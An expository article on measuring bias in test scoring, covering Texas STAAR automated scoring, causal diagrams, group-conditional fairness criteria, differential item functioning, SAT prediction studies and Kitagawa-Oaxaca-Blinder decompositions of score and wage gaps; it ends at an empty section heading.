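# Measuring bias in test scoring: group-conditional comparisons and causal decompositions

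## Test scores, algorithmic decisions and the causes of a group gap

Research on bias in test scoring examines whether a test, or the procedure for marking it, unfairly disadvantages some groups of people. The field developed in the United States in the 1960s, with a focus on tests for jobs and college admission, and has grown again since statistical and language models began to assign scores. Most studies start from a group gap, the raw difference between two groups in average score or rate of favourable decisions. A gap alone is not evidence of bias, because the groups may differ in the skill itself. One tradition therefore compares people from different groups who match on some variable, such as ability. Another investigates which causes produced the gap and how much each contributed. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, describes this as a division between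 detecting a disparity and explaining it.

A dispute of this kind is under way in Texas. Since December 2023, the state's education agency has used automated scoring, in which a statistical or language model assigns the scores, for open-ended answers on its school exams, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the state received 2,758 requests to rescore written reading answers in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. Human scorers handled every rescore, and the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores. The automated engine had originally assigned 58% of those scores, and people had assigned 42%. A fuller reprint of the same Texas Tribune story, San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), reports that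 about 3.2 million students took the reading tests that spring and that fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers changed score.

In spring 2024 the engine alone scored about 72% of responses, according to the Texas Education Agency's technical audit, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. If that share was similar in 2026, machine-scored answers were less common among the corrected scores (58%) than among all answers. This comparison doesn't rule out a problem with the engine, because districts choose which answers to send back. Scoring errors also arise without the engine. Menchaca (2026) reported in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that about 27,200 students gained credit in a separate 2026 review for short typed answers the engine had never graded.

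Counts of corrections do not compare groups, and the gaps between groups in Texas are large. The Texas Education Agency's *2026 STAAR Results* (2026) reports that 82% of Asian students met grade level in reading and English, compared with 69% of white students, 48% of Hispanic students and 45% of African American students. The rate was 44% among economically disadvantaged students and 55% among all students statewide. The statewide figure includes disadvantaged students, so the gap between them and other students is wider than 11 points. If disadvantaged students make up about 59% of test-takers, as they did in the audit's 2024 sample, the rate for other students is roughly 71% and the gap is about 27 points.

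The engine could have contributed to that gap. The Texas Education Agency audit compared human and machine scores for the same answers within seven overlapping student groups, and the average differences ranged from −0.05 to 0.03 standard deviations. Differences that small could explain only a small part of a 27-point gap, provided that the human scores are a sound standard and the engine still performs as it did in 2024. Most of the gap would then have causes other than the engine, and it is harder to decide whether to call that part bias.

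### From proficiency to decision

In everyday talk about test results, people tend to confuse proficiency, responses, scores and decisions. Proficiency is the skill the test developers intend to measure, here reading and writing at a given grade, and nobody observes it directly. A response is what the student writes or selects during the test. A score is the number that a scorer gives the response, or that a formula computes from several such numbers. A decision is what somebody does with the score, such as placing a student in a performance level or admitting an applicant. A difference between groups can arise at any of these points, including those where no algorithm is involved.

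Two groups of students can answer a question differently even when they are equally proficient in the subject. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) discusses a question from the 2019 Regents Algebra I exam in New York State that students could solve only if they knew that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle has three. A student who is still learning English may know the algebra but not those words. The paper's other example is a question about basketball from the SAT, the American college admissions test. It had the largest difference between the sexes on the 1987 exam, with about 27% more males than females answering correctly. This is a raw gap between males and females who were not matched on mathematical ability, so on its own it cannot separate the effect of the basketball setting from a difference in mathematical ability.

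An algorithm can enter when test responses are scored. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the procedure. Educators first agree on sample answers that exemplify each score point, and human scorers train on them. The scoring engine then learns from field-test answers and their human scores to predict the score a person would give each new answer. Before using the engine, the agency requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. During the exam the engine scores every English-language answer. People then rescore at least a quarter of the answers, and their score is final. In 2024 these included a random tenth, as a check, and answers that the engine had flagged as unusual or scored with low confidence. Essays of fewer than nine words automatically received a zero, and no person read them. Only humans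 score the Spanish versions.

Because the engine is designed to predict human scores, it can reproduce the errors that human scorers tend to make. Close agreement between engine and human scores therefore shows that the engine predicts human scores well, but not necessarily that it measures proficiency well.

The scores are then combined, sometimes with a single line of arithmetic. A STAAR essay earns up to three points for its ideas and two for its command of language conventions. The reported essay score is the sum of two readings, for a maximum of ten, and is added to the scores on the other questions. The SAT long deducted a fraction of a point for each wrong answer, which put students who disliked guessing at a disadvantage even when they had a fair idea of the answer. If reluctance to guess is more common in one group, such a formula can widen the gap between groups even though it doesn't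 use group membership.

The last step applies a cut-off. STAAR has four performance levels, and near a boundary a single point can change a student's level. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary of the Tribune's October story, reports that the agency automatically rescored essays by students who were one point from the next level, and that a couple of points can decide whether a student graduates. The scores also count toward school ratings. If one school receives five failing ratings in a row, the state's education commissioner may replace the district's elected board, and the schools that most often reach that threshold teach mainly Black, Hispanic and low-income students, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The gap in pass rates between groups also depends on how many students score near the cut-off, so a small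 gap in average scores can produce a large gap in pass rates, and a large gap in average scores can be hidden.

### Causal diagrams and their vocabulary

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main guidelines for the American testing profession, acknowledge that a difference in outcomes often has no obvious source. In most cases, according to the 2014 edition as quoted by Suk, "it may be some combination of real differences and bias". Separating the two requires a causal claim.

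A causal diagram represents causal claims as arrows between points, where each point is a variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second even if everything else in the diagram were held fixed. Leaving an arrow out asserts that no such effect exists, which is often a stronger claim than including one. Data can show that a diagram is wrong but can rarely identify the right one, so an analyst has to defend the arrows with knowledge of schools and tests.

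A confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether classifying a child as an English learner lowers the child's mathematics score. A family's recent arrival in the country makes the classification more likely, and it may also lower the score because the child has missed months of school. English learners would then score lower even if the classification had no effect. Suk and Lyu allow for such confounders when comparing English learners with other students, but they assume there are none for gender, because family circumstances do not determine a child's sex.

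A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. In the bicycle question, vocabulary is a mediator: limited exposure to English leaves a student without the word, and the missing word leads to the wrong answer. Proficiency can be a mediator too. If one group receives worse teaching, its members become less proficient and then write weaker essays, so the teaching lowers the score by way of proficiency. Suk draws ability in this position, between group membership and the response, and adds a separate arrow straight from group membership to the response for whatever ability does not explain. (Whether group membership can be a cause at all is a matter of dispute.)

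A collider is a variable that two others influence. Those two become associated when an analyst holds the collider constant, even if they were unrelated before. Texas's rescoring requests can illustrate this. Districts pay $50 for a rescore that leaves the score unchanged, so a request plausibly depends on both how doubtful the score looks and how much money the district can risk. Suppose that the engine makes mistakes at the same rate in rich and poor districts, but rich districts can afford to send in any score that seems a little low, while poor ones send only their most glaring cases. Among the rescored answers, those from poor districts will then contain a higher share of mistakes. An analyst who studied only the rescored answers would wrongly conclude that the engine is harder on students from poor districts. The request is the collider, and restricting the data to requested rescores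 holds it constant.

An intervention is an action that sets a variable to a chosen value, unlike observing people who already have that value. Students who know the word "tricycle" may do better in algebra for many reasons, such as more years of schooling in English, so comparing them with students who do not know it shows only an association. Printing the number of wheels in the question is an intervention. If the exam board gave the reworded question to a random half of the students, any difference in results between the halves, beyond chance, would be an effect of the wording. For the basketball question, Suk and Lyu propose asking how a girl would have done if her exposure to sport had been typical of boys, rather than how she would have done as a boy. A school could in principle change her exposure to sport.

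### A worked example

Real test data never come with the true causes attached, which makes it hard to check whether a measure of bias has found what it claims to find. A small artificial example avoids the problem, because its author decides what the causes are. The example here has two groups and four variables. R is group membership, equal to 1 for a member of the disadvantaged group and 0 for anyone else. X is background resources, such as family income and the quality of local schools. T is proficiency and S is the score that a machine assigns. Three equations generate the data:

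X = −1R + u₁

T = 0.5X − 0.2R + u₂

S = T − 0.1R + u₃

The u terms are noise, which covers everything else that makes individuals differ. Each has mean zero and is independent of R and of the other u terms. The causal diagram for these equations has the following links.

| Link | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R and X (no arrow between them) | −1 | History has left the disadvantaged group with one unit less of resources on average |
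| X → T | 0.5 | One more unit of resources raises proficiency by half a point |
| R → T | −0.2 | At equal resources, members of the disadvantaged group end up 0.2 points less proficient, for instance because teachers expect less of them |
| T → S | 1 | One more point of proficiency raises the score by one point |
| R → S | −0.1 | At equal proficiency, the machine gives members of the disadvantaged group 0.1 points less |

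The equation for X has the same form as the other two, but its −1 is an association between R and X, not an effect of R on X. Past events, such as the exclusion of some families from good jobs and neighbourhoods, shaped both who belongs to the disadvantaged group today and what resources those families have. That history is a confounder, and it affects proficiency through X. T is a mediator between R and S, and it is also a collider because arrows from both R and X point to it.

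The group gap in S follows by substitution. Putting the equation for T into the equation for S gives

S = 0.5X − 0.3R + u₂ + u₃

and replacing X in turn gives

S = −0.8R + 0.5u₁ + u₂ + u₃.

The noise averages zero in both groups, so the average score is 0 when R is 0 and −0.8 when R is 1, a group gap of −0.8 points. Larger noise would spread individual scores more widely, and more members of the disadvantaged group would outscore members of the other, but the gap in averages would not change. The same steps give a gap of −1 in resources and −0.7 in proficiency.

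A real testing agency could not read these figures directly off its data. It has S and R, may have some record of X, and has at best an error-prone stand-in for T, such as a human score or the student's results on other questions. With only scores and group labels, an analyst would see the −0.8 gap but could not distinguish this case from one in which both groups are equally proficient and the machine takes 0.8 points off every answer from the disadvantaged group. Almost everyone would call the whole gap bias in that second case. It is less clear how much of the −0.8 is bias in the example, where the machine takes off 0.1 points and the other 0.7 are already there before it scores any answers.

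## Fairness criteria that compare groups conditionally

How much of the −0.8 gap in the worked example counts as bias depends partly on which people the analyst compares. A group-conditional comparison matches people on some variable, then looks for a difference between groups among those who match. Without matching, the whole gap remains. Matching on proficiency reduces it to −0.1, which is the deduction the machine itself applies.

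An analyst can also compare people with equal scores and ask whether they are equally proficient. If the scoring contained no noise, a member of the disadvantaged group would be 0.1 points more proficient than someone outside it with the same score, because the machine took 0.1 points off. Suppose instead that noise (u₃) accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores within each group. Among people who score exactly 0, those outside the disadvantaged group are average for their group, and their proficiency averages 0. Those in the disadvantaged group are 0.8 points above their group's average score, but only four-fifths of that lead, or 0.64 points, reflects proficiency, and the rest is noise. Adding 0.64 to their group's average proficiency of −0.7 gives −0.06, so they are slightly less proficient on average than the others with the same score.

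The machine gives members of the disadvantaged group lower scores than equally proficient people outside it, yet they are slightly less proficient than other people with the same score. An analyst would therefore report a bias against the group when matching on proficiency, but a slight bias in its favour when matching on the score.

### Why the criteria conflict

Pass-fail decisions show the conflict more clearly. Suppose that 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and that a test passes 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified in both groups.

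| Out of every 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and pass | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and pass | 8 | 14 |
| All who pass | 56 | 38 |
| Share of passers who are qualified | 86% | 63% |
| Share of those who fail who are qualified | 27% | 10% |

In the formulas below, R is group membership as before, Y is 1 for a qualified person and D is 1 for a person who passes. One criterion asks for equal selection rates, so that P(D = 1 | R) is the same in both groups. It holds nothing constant, and this test fails it with pass rates of 56% and 38%. (Group B's rate is 68% of group A's, below the four-fifths benchmark that American regulators use for hiring.)

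The equal error rates criterion requires that people with the same true outcome Y have the same probability of passing, P(D = 1 | Y, R), whatever their group R. The test meets this criterion because a qualified person has an 80% chance of passing and an unqualified person a 20% chance in both groups. Equal predictive value requires that people with the same test result D have the same probability of being qualified, P(Y = 1 | D, R), whatever their group. The test fails this criterion because 86% of group A's passers are qualified, compared with only 63% of group B's.

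Both failures occur because the groups have different rates of qualification. If a share p of a group is qualified, the group's pass rate is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. Two groups with different values of p can have the same pass rate only if the test passes qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

Predictive value is easiest to calculate using odds. The odds that a member of group A is qualified are 60 to 40. Qualified people pass 80% of the time and unqualified people 20%, so a pass multiplies the odds by 4. This raises them to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. In group B, the odds start at 30 to 70, and a pass raises them to 12 to 7, or 63%. Both predictive values would be 100% if the test never passed an unqualified person.

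Moving the cut-off for group B alone does not end the conflict, because matching group A's pass rates requires lowering it and matching group A's predictive value requires raising it. A stricter cut-off might pass 42% of group B's qualified members and 3% of its unqualified members. About 15% of the group would then pass, and 86% of those who passed would be qualified, as in group A. But a qualified member of group B would have a 42% chance of passing, compared with 80% for a qualified member of group A.

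### The test-fairness debate

American test researchers worked out most of these criteria between 1966 and 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell's *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019) traces the debate to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act outlawed racial discrimination by larger employers and by universities that received federal money, and people soon asked whether the tests those institutions used were discriminatory.

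T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first quantitative definition in *Test Bias* (1966). Under this definition, a test is biased for members of a group if predictions from it are consistently too high or too low for them. To check this, an analyst fits a single regression line that predicts a later outcome, such as first-year college grades, from everyone's test scores. The test overpredicts for a group if its members earn lower grades than the line predicts, and underpredicts if they earn higher grades. The definition therefore compares people with equal scores, who should do equally well later, on average, whatever their group.

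Cleary applied the rule to Black and white students at three integrated colleges. At the two eastern colleges, the groups' regression lines did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades, which by this definition is a slight bias in their favour. Later arguments started from the journal version, Cleary's *Test Bias* (1968).

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a common regression line does not make selection fair. A group with lower average scores can lose many more places than its members' later success would justify. Thorndike proposed that institutions select people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. In the example above, 56 people pass for every 60 qualified in group A and 38 pass for every 30 qualified in group B, so the test is too generous to group B under Thorndike's rule.

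Thorndike's rule depends heavily on how success is defined. *A Note on the Determination of "Acceptable" Performance* shows that, under the usual assumptions about how scores and performance are distributed, a suitable definition can reconcile any disparity in selection with the rule. When the two groups' performance follows overlapping bell curves, raising the threshold for success proportionally reduces the success rate more in the group with the lower average, so an institution could justify almost any ratio of selection rates by its choice of threshold.

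In *Bias in Selection*, Nancy Cole calls a procedure fair if applicants who would succeed in the job or course have the same chance of selection in every group. Cole applies the competing rules to the same hypothetical applicants. In one case, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. A single regression line fits both groups, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition. However, minority applicants have lower average scores, and 31% of them would succeed, compared with 50% of majority applicants. The table below includes Richard Darlington's proposal that selectors openly decide how much extra they value a minority applicant and add that amount to the predicted outcome.

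| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Predicted outcome at the cut-off | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | Ratio of people selected to people who would succeed | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole | Chance of selection for people who would succeed | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington | Predicted outcome, after a bonus of 0.5 for minority applicants | 20% | 20% |

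Cole's rule leads an institution to select somewhat more applicants who would fail than a rule by Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass, which requires the same minimum chance of success from everyone. In the two of Cole's five cases where the difference was largest, the share of selected applicants who would succeed fell from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%.

Cole considered this acceptable, especially for public institutions. When a test predicts poorly for one group, Cleary's rule can exclude nearly all its members, even though the institution is responsible for finding a good predictor. In one of the five cases, it selects no minority applicants, although 16% of them could succeed. The counterargument is that Cole's rule sometimes selects one applicant over another whose predicted outcome is better. Thorndike had already accepted that treating individuals fairly according to their predicted outcomes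 would always conflict with treating groups fairly according to their success rates.

Darlington had shown in 1971 how far apart the rules are by writing each as a correlation. If group membership correlates 0.2 with the later outcome and the test score correlates 0.5 with that outcome, each rule allows a different correlation between the score and group membership in a fair test.

- By Cleary's rule, 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.
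- By Thorndike's rule, 0.2.
- By a rule that holds the outcome constant, as Cole's does, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- By a rule of equal average scores, 0.

Cleary's rule therefore allows a less accurate test to have a wider group gap, while the rule that holds the outcome constant requires a narrower one. If the score's correlation with the outcome fell below 0.2, Cleary's rule would require a correlation between group and score above 1, which is impossible. The first three rules agree only if the test predicts the outcome perfectly or the groups do not differ in the outcome.

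In 1973 Robert Linn described, but did not recommend, a criterion of equal predictive value across groups among the people selected. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added versions of Cole's and Linn's criteria that apply to rejection instead of selection. They didn't recommend these either. They thought an institution should state how much it values each outcome, including the reduction of disadvantage, and choose the procedure with the highest expected value.

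Research on such definitions then nearly stopped. Cole wrote in 2001 that about thirty years of work had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness. Machine-learning researchers took up the subject starting around 2011 and arrived at many of the same criteria. Hutchinson and Mitchell match the two sets as follows.

| What the analyst holds constant | Test-fairness debate | Machine-learning name |
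|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Darlington's zero correlation | Demographic parity, or independence |
| True outcome, among people who would succeed | Cole | Equality of opportunity |
| True outcome, among everyone | Petersen and Novick | Equalised odds, or separation |
| Decision, among people selected | Linn | Predictive parity |
| Decision, among everyone | Petersen and Novick | Sufficiency |
| Score | Cleary | Sufficiency, if scores and outcomes follow normal distributions |

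Hutchinson and Mitchell know of no machine-learning counterpart to Thorndike's rule. They point out that Cleary judged the test itself, while Thorndike, Linn and Cole judged a particular use of it. A test can meet Cole's criterion at one cut-off and fail it at another.

### Bias in single questions

During this debate, other researchers began to look for bias in individual questions. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference between groups in the chance of answering an item correctly among people of equal proficiency. If X is 1 for a correct answer, T is proficiency and R is group, an item is free of DIF when P(X = 1 | T, R) is the same for both groups at every level of T. This has the same form as the requirement of equal error rates, with proficiency in place of the later outcome. The SAT's basketball question shows DIF only if boys do better on it than girls of equal mathematical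 ability.

Analysts can't observe proficiency directly, so they usually match people on their total test score. Suppose that 100 boys and 100 girls have the same total, and that 70 of the boys and 50 of the girls answer a certain question correctly. If sex made no difference, 60 of the 120 correct answers should come from boys, so the boys have 10 more than expected.

The Mantel-Haenszel test computes this surplus at each total score and sums the results. It then subtracts 0.5 from the absolute value of the sum as a correction, squares the result and divides by the variance expected by chance. For this one score level, the statistic is 9.5² / 12.06, or about 7.5. If the question had no DIF, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so the analyst flags the question.

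Surpluses can cancel, however. If a question favours boys among weak students and girls among strong ones, the sum may be close to zero. Logistic regression can detect this pattern. The analyst fits the model

logit P(X = 1) = β₀ + β₁T + β₂R + β₃TR,

where logit is the logarithm of the odds and T is in practice a test score or an estimate of ability. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, one group has the advantage at every level of ability, which is uniform DIF. If β₃ differs from zero, the size or even the direction of the advantage changes with ability, and the DIF is nonuniform.

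Content experts usually review a flagged question and decide whether to revise or remove it. They need to, because DIF shows that something other than the measured ability separates the groups, without identifying what it is. (Suk and Lyu's causal version of DIF asks instead what a change in group membership would do to the answer.)

Matching on the total score is also partly circular, because the total includes the questions under suspicion. *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT*, from FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of tests, quotes William Angoff of the Educational Testing Service calling the usual matching measure "unsatisfactory" in 1987. If every question disadvantaged a group equally, the group's totals would also fall, and no single question would stand out.

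The same definition applies to scoring engines as well as questions. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* calls a trained model biased if it predicts different scores for groups with the same true level. By that standard, the machine in the worked example has a bias of −0.1, the group difference that remains after matching on T.

### From questions to decisions

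An algorithm that makes decisions about people can be checked in much the same way as a test question. In *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Suk and Han (2023) replace the correct answer with a favourable or unfavourable decision D. They replace proficiency with an allowable covariate W, which they call a "fair attribute", meaning a characteristic that the analyst considers an acceptable basis for different outcomes. An algorithm shows differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) if people with the same W have different chances of the decision depending on their group R, so that P(D = 1 | W, R) varies with R. As with DIF, the difference can be uniform or nonuniform.

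Suk and Han tried this on decisions to make a child repeat a year of school. They used data on 11,532 children from a national study of American children who were in kindergarten in autumn 1998. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict which children schools had held back, using 60 characteristics that included gender, race, ethnicity and poverty. The algorithm recommended holding a child back if the predicted probability reached a threshold, which Suk and Han varied from 0.25 to 0.50. The allowable covariate was general academic ability, which they estimated from six tests of reading, mathematics and general knowledge taken during the kindergarten year.

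The rate of recommendations differed significantly between groups at every threshold, for all four protected characteristics. Among children matched on ability, the result depended on the threshold. At thresholds up to 0.40, the Mantel-Haenszel test, logistic regression and a third method based on prediction errors all detected DAF by gender, race and ethnicity. Only the third method detected DAF by poverty. Where logistic regression and the third method could distinguish uniform from nonuniform DAF, they detected nonuniform DAF, meaning that the disparity between groups changed with the child's ability.

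Suk and Han conclude that a threshold above 0.40 can make the algorithm free of DAF. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because it consists of tests that found no significant difference. Few children in the data repeated the year, and a higher threshold leaves fewer recommendations to compare, so a real disparity is harder to detect.

The choice of covariate also matters. Suk and Han chose test scores because they think retention should depend on general ability. Someone who believed that the kindergarten tests were biased, or that maturity should also count, would match on something else and might reach a different conclusion. The model was also trained on schools' past decisions about whom to hold back, which are not an independent record of which children needed another year.

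Checking one characteristic at a time can miss a disparity. For example, among children with equal test scores, an algorithm might hold back 12% of Black girls, 8% of Black boys, 8% of white girls and 12% of white boys. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 10% for Black children, white children, girls and boys, so separate checks by race and by gender find no disparity. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (Suk and Han, 2024) extends the method to such cases by testing whether the disparity on one characteristic changes with another.

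### Predicting college grades

Cleary's rule is still a common way to examine admissions tests, and it has now been applied at far more than three colleges. *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019), a study for the College Board, which owns the SAT, covers more than 223,000 students at 171 four-year colleges. SAT scores and high-school grades tended to overpredict first-year college grades for underrepresented minority students, for men and for students whose parents had less education, and slightly underpredicted them for women.

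Earlier studies had found the same pattern for Black and Hispanic students and for men. They also found that the overprediction for Black and Hispanic students was often worse when colleges relied on high-school grades alone, and that adding test scores usually reduced it.

By Cleary's definition, then, the SAT is biased in favour of Black and Hispanic applicants and against women. This does not imply that the test overstates Black students' ability. In the worked example, an ordinary amount of noise in the scores was enough to make predictions too high for a group that the machine was marking down. Marini and colleagues mention measurement error as one of several proposed explanations, along with the quality of earlier schooling, students' experiences at college and differences in how strictly courses are graded. Schooling could matter even if race made no difference within any one school.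 If students of every background from poorly funded high schools earn lower college grades than their scores predict, a national regression line will overpredict grades for the groups most likely to attend those schools.

A strong relationship between scores and grades also leaves open whether a test is biased. The College Fix, an American news site, presents research on several highly selective colleges by John Friedman and colleagues as evidence that the tests are not biased. It reports that, with race, gender and socioeconomic status held constant, test scores predicted academic outcomes with a slope four times that of high-school grades. This slope shows that scores help predict grades at these colleges. But a regression that holds race constant gives each group its own intercept, and Cleary's rule concerns whether those intercepts differ, which the slope does not show.

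A more basic objection is that college grades may themselves be biased. Thorndike complained in 1971 that the debate had treated the later outcome as a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure. Suppose instructors gave one group a tenth of a grade point less for work of the same quality. A test that predicted the quality of everyone's work equally well would then overpredict that group's grades by a tenth of a point, compared with other students with the same scores. Under Cleary's rule, the instructors' bias would count as bias in the test.

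Grades can mislead even when instructors are not prejudiced. *An In-Depth Exploration of SAT Math Scores* (Westrick, Marini and Shaw, 2025) reports the first mathematics grades of 152,829 students at 54 colleges. Students who took statistics had an average SAT Math score of 591 and an average grade of 3.08, while those who took calculus averaged 670 and 3.01. The same grade evidently does not mean the same thing in both courses. If women chose statistics more often than men with the same scores, they would tend to earn better grades than the test predicted, and the SAT would appear biased against them.

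Standards also shift over time. Between the students who entered in 2018 and those who entered in 2022, average SAT scores at these colleges fell by 0.23 standard deviations, while mathematics grades rose by 0.06. A regression line fitted to the earlier students would therefore underpredict the later students' grades, even if the test had not changed. Cleary's rule can also fail to detect a real bias when the test and the grades it predicts are biased against a group in the same way, because the predictions can then be accurate for everyone.

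## Splitting a score gap into explained and unexplained parts

Matching people on a single variable becomes awkward when groups differ in many ways. Economists and sociologists often use regression instead to divide the gap between groups into two parts. The explained part is what the regression attributes to differences in measured characteristics, such as family income or years of schooling, and the unexplained part is the remainder. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa introduced the idea in 1955 to compare two rates. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published regression versions in 1973, and the method is now known as the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

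### Two regressions and one subtraction

Suppose an analyst has one characteristic, X, and fits a separate line for each group. Group 1 is the disadvantaged group and group 0 is everyone else.

Group 0: S = a₀ + b₀X + error

Group 1: S = a₁ + b₁X + error

A least-squares line passes through its group's averages, so the errors average zero. Writing a bar for an average, the gap is therefore

S̄₁ − S̄₀ = (a₁ + b₁X̄₁) − (a₀ + b₀X̄₀).

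Adding b₀X̄₁ and subtracting it again changes nothing, but it allows the terms to be regrouped:

S̄₁ − S̄₀ = b₀(X̄₁ − X̄₀) + (a₁ − a₀) + (b₁ − b₀)X̄₁.

The explained part is b₀(X̄₁ − X̄₀), the difference in average X multiplied by group 0's coefficient. The unexplained part is the sum of the other two terms, the differences in intercepts and coefficients, and equals the vertical distance between the two lines at group 1's average X. With several characteristics, the explained part is the sum of these products, one for each characteristic.

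In the worked example, an analyst whose only covariate is background resources (X) would fit the lines S = 0.5X for group 0 and S = −0.3 + 0.5X for group 1. Average resources are 0 in group 0 and −1 in group 1, so the explained part is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 and the unexplained part is −0.3.

Now suppose the analyst also has data on proficiency (T). The lines become S = T and S = T − 0.1. The coefficient on resources (X) drops to zero because resources affect the score only through proficiency. Average proficiency is 0 in one group and −0.7 in the other.

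| Variables in the regression | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.8 |
| X | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| X and T | −0.7 | −0.1 |

Every row uses the same students, scores and machine, and only the list of variables changes. Yet one analyst would report that 38% of the gap is unexplained, and another 13%.

If the analyst adds the variables one at a time and attributes to each the change it makes, the split also depends on their order. If X is entered first, resources account for −0.5 and proficiency for a further −0.2. If T is entered first, proficiency accounts for the whole −0.7 and resources for nothing. The total is the same, but a reader of the second analysis might conclude that poverty has no bearing on scores.

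### The choice of reference group

The derivation used group 0's coefficient, but adding and subtracting b₁X̄₀ would have been equally valid. The explained part would then be b₁(X̄₁ − X̄₀). The choice makes no difference in the worked example, because both groups gain half a point per unit of resources. Suppose instead that group 1's line were S = −0.5 + 0.3X. The gap would still be −0.8, but the explained part would be −0.5 with group 0's coefficient and −0.3 with group 1's, leaving −0.3 and −0.5 unexplained, respectively.

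Both answers are valid because the two calculations apply different coefficients to the same shortfall in resources. *Decomposition methods*, by Giesecke and Jann, lists several compromises. Averaging the two coefficients gives an explained part of −0.4. Weighting them by group size gives −0.45 if the disadvantaged group makes up a quarter of the students.

Another proposal is to fit one line to everyone, ignoring group, and use its slope. This moves some of the unexplained difference into the explained part. In the original example, if the groups are the same size and resources have a variance of 1 within each, the common line has a slope of 0.56 instead of 0.5. Members of the disadvantaged group have fewer resources, and they also score 0.3 points lower than members of the other group with the same resources. The common line attributes some of those 0.3 points to resources. Adding an indicator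 for group membership to the regression returns the slope to 0.5.

Analysts sometimes divide the unexplained part between intercepts and coefficients. In the altered example, the intercepts contribute −0.5 and the coefficients +0.2. If the analyst measured resources on a scale whose zero was 10 units lower, the intercepts would contribute +1.5 and the coefficients −1.8. The sum is −0.3 either way, so the division reflects only the choice of scale. Categories such as region raise a similar problem. IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* warns that detailed results depend on which category the analyst omits.

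### Test scores and the Black-white wage gap

The best-known dispute over explained and unexplained parts concerns the wage gap between Black and white workers, with a test score as the explanatory variable. Before Neal and Johnson (1996), studies usually compared workers with similar schooling, occupations and experience, and attributed at least a third to a half of the gap to discrimination. In *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences*, Neal and Johnson objected that employers' discrimination can affect a worker's occupation, experience and later schooling, so they wanted a measure of skill from before people started work.

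Neal and Johnson used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which followed 12,686 Americans born between 1957 and 1964. In 1980, more than 90% of them took a set of military aptitude tests, four of which make up the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT). Neal and Johnson kept only people born after 1961, who were 18 or younger when tested, and analyzed the hourly wages of 1,593 men and 1,446 women in 1990 and 1991. For each sex, they fitted a single regression to all racial and ethnic groups together, with an indicator for Black workers. The coefficient on that indicator is the unexplained part of the wage gap.

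With only age and ethnicity in the regression, Black men earned 0.244 less than white men in log wages, or about 22% less. Adding the AFQT score reduced the gap to 0.072, or about 7%. The reduction is the explained part of the gap, since Black men scored about one standard deviation lower on average and a standard deviation corresponded to about 0.17 in log wages. For women, adding the score changed the gap from −0.185 to +0.035, a small and statistically insignificant advantage for Black women. Adding years of schooling instead of the test score reduced the men's gap by only a fifth.

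Neal and Johnson concluded that the wage gap among young adults mainly reflected a gap in skills, although they found some evidence of current discrimination. They wanted research to focus on the obstacles Black children face in acquiring skills.

They also checked whether the test was biased. A National Academy of Sciences study had measured how well people in 23 military occupations performed actual tasks, such as land navigation and first aid. A single regression line predicted performance about as well for both races and, if anything, slightly overpredicted it for Black personnel. This check applies Cleary's rule, which can miss a bias against a group when the scores are noisy, as in the worked example.

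Wage comparisons also leave out people without jobs, and more Black men than white men were out of work. When Neal and Johnson assigned these men a very low wage and compared medians, the gap was −0.352 before adjusting for the test score and −0.134 after. The score still explained more than 60% of the gap, but the unexplained part was nearly twice as large as when they compared only men with wages.

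*Racial Inequality in the 21st Century* (Fryer, 2010) extended the analysis to unemployment, incarceration and health, and argued that discrimination had become less important as an explanation of racial inequality. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) reports that controlling for AFQT scores reduced the difference in log wages by 72%. The American Prospect gives Fryer's wage gap for men as 39.4% before the adjustment and 10.9% after it. After the adjustment, Black women went from earning 13.1% less than white women to earning 12.7% more.

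Fryer later gave a more striking figure in a talk, Issues in Science and Technology's *21st Century Inequality*, citing a gap of 28% that shrank to 0.6% among people with equal test scores. He may have combined the sexes, in which case the men's remaining shortfall and the women's advantage would roughly cancel. He added that he was not claiming discrimination had disappeared.

### Schooling at equal test scores

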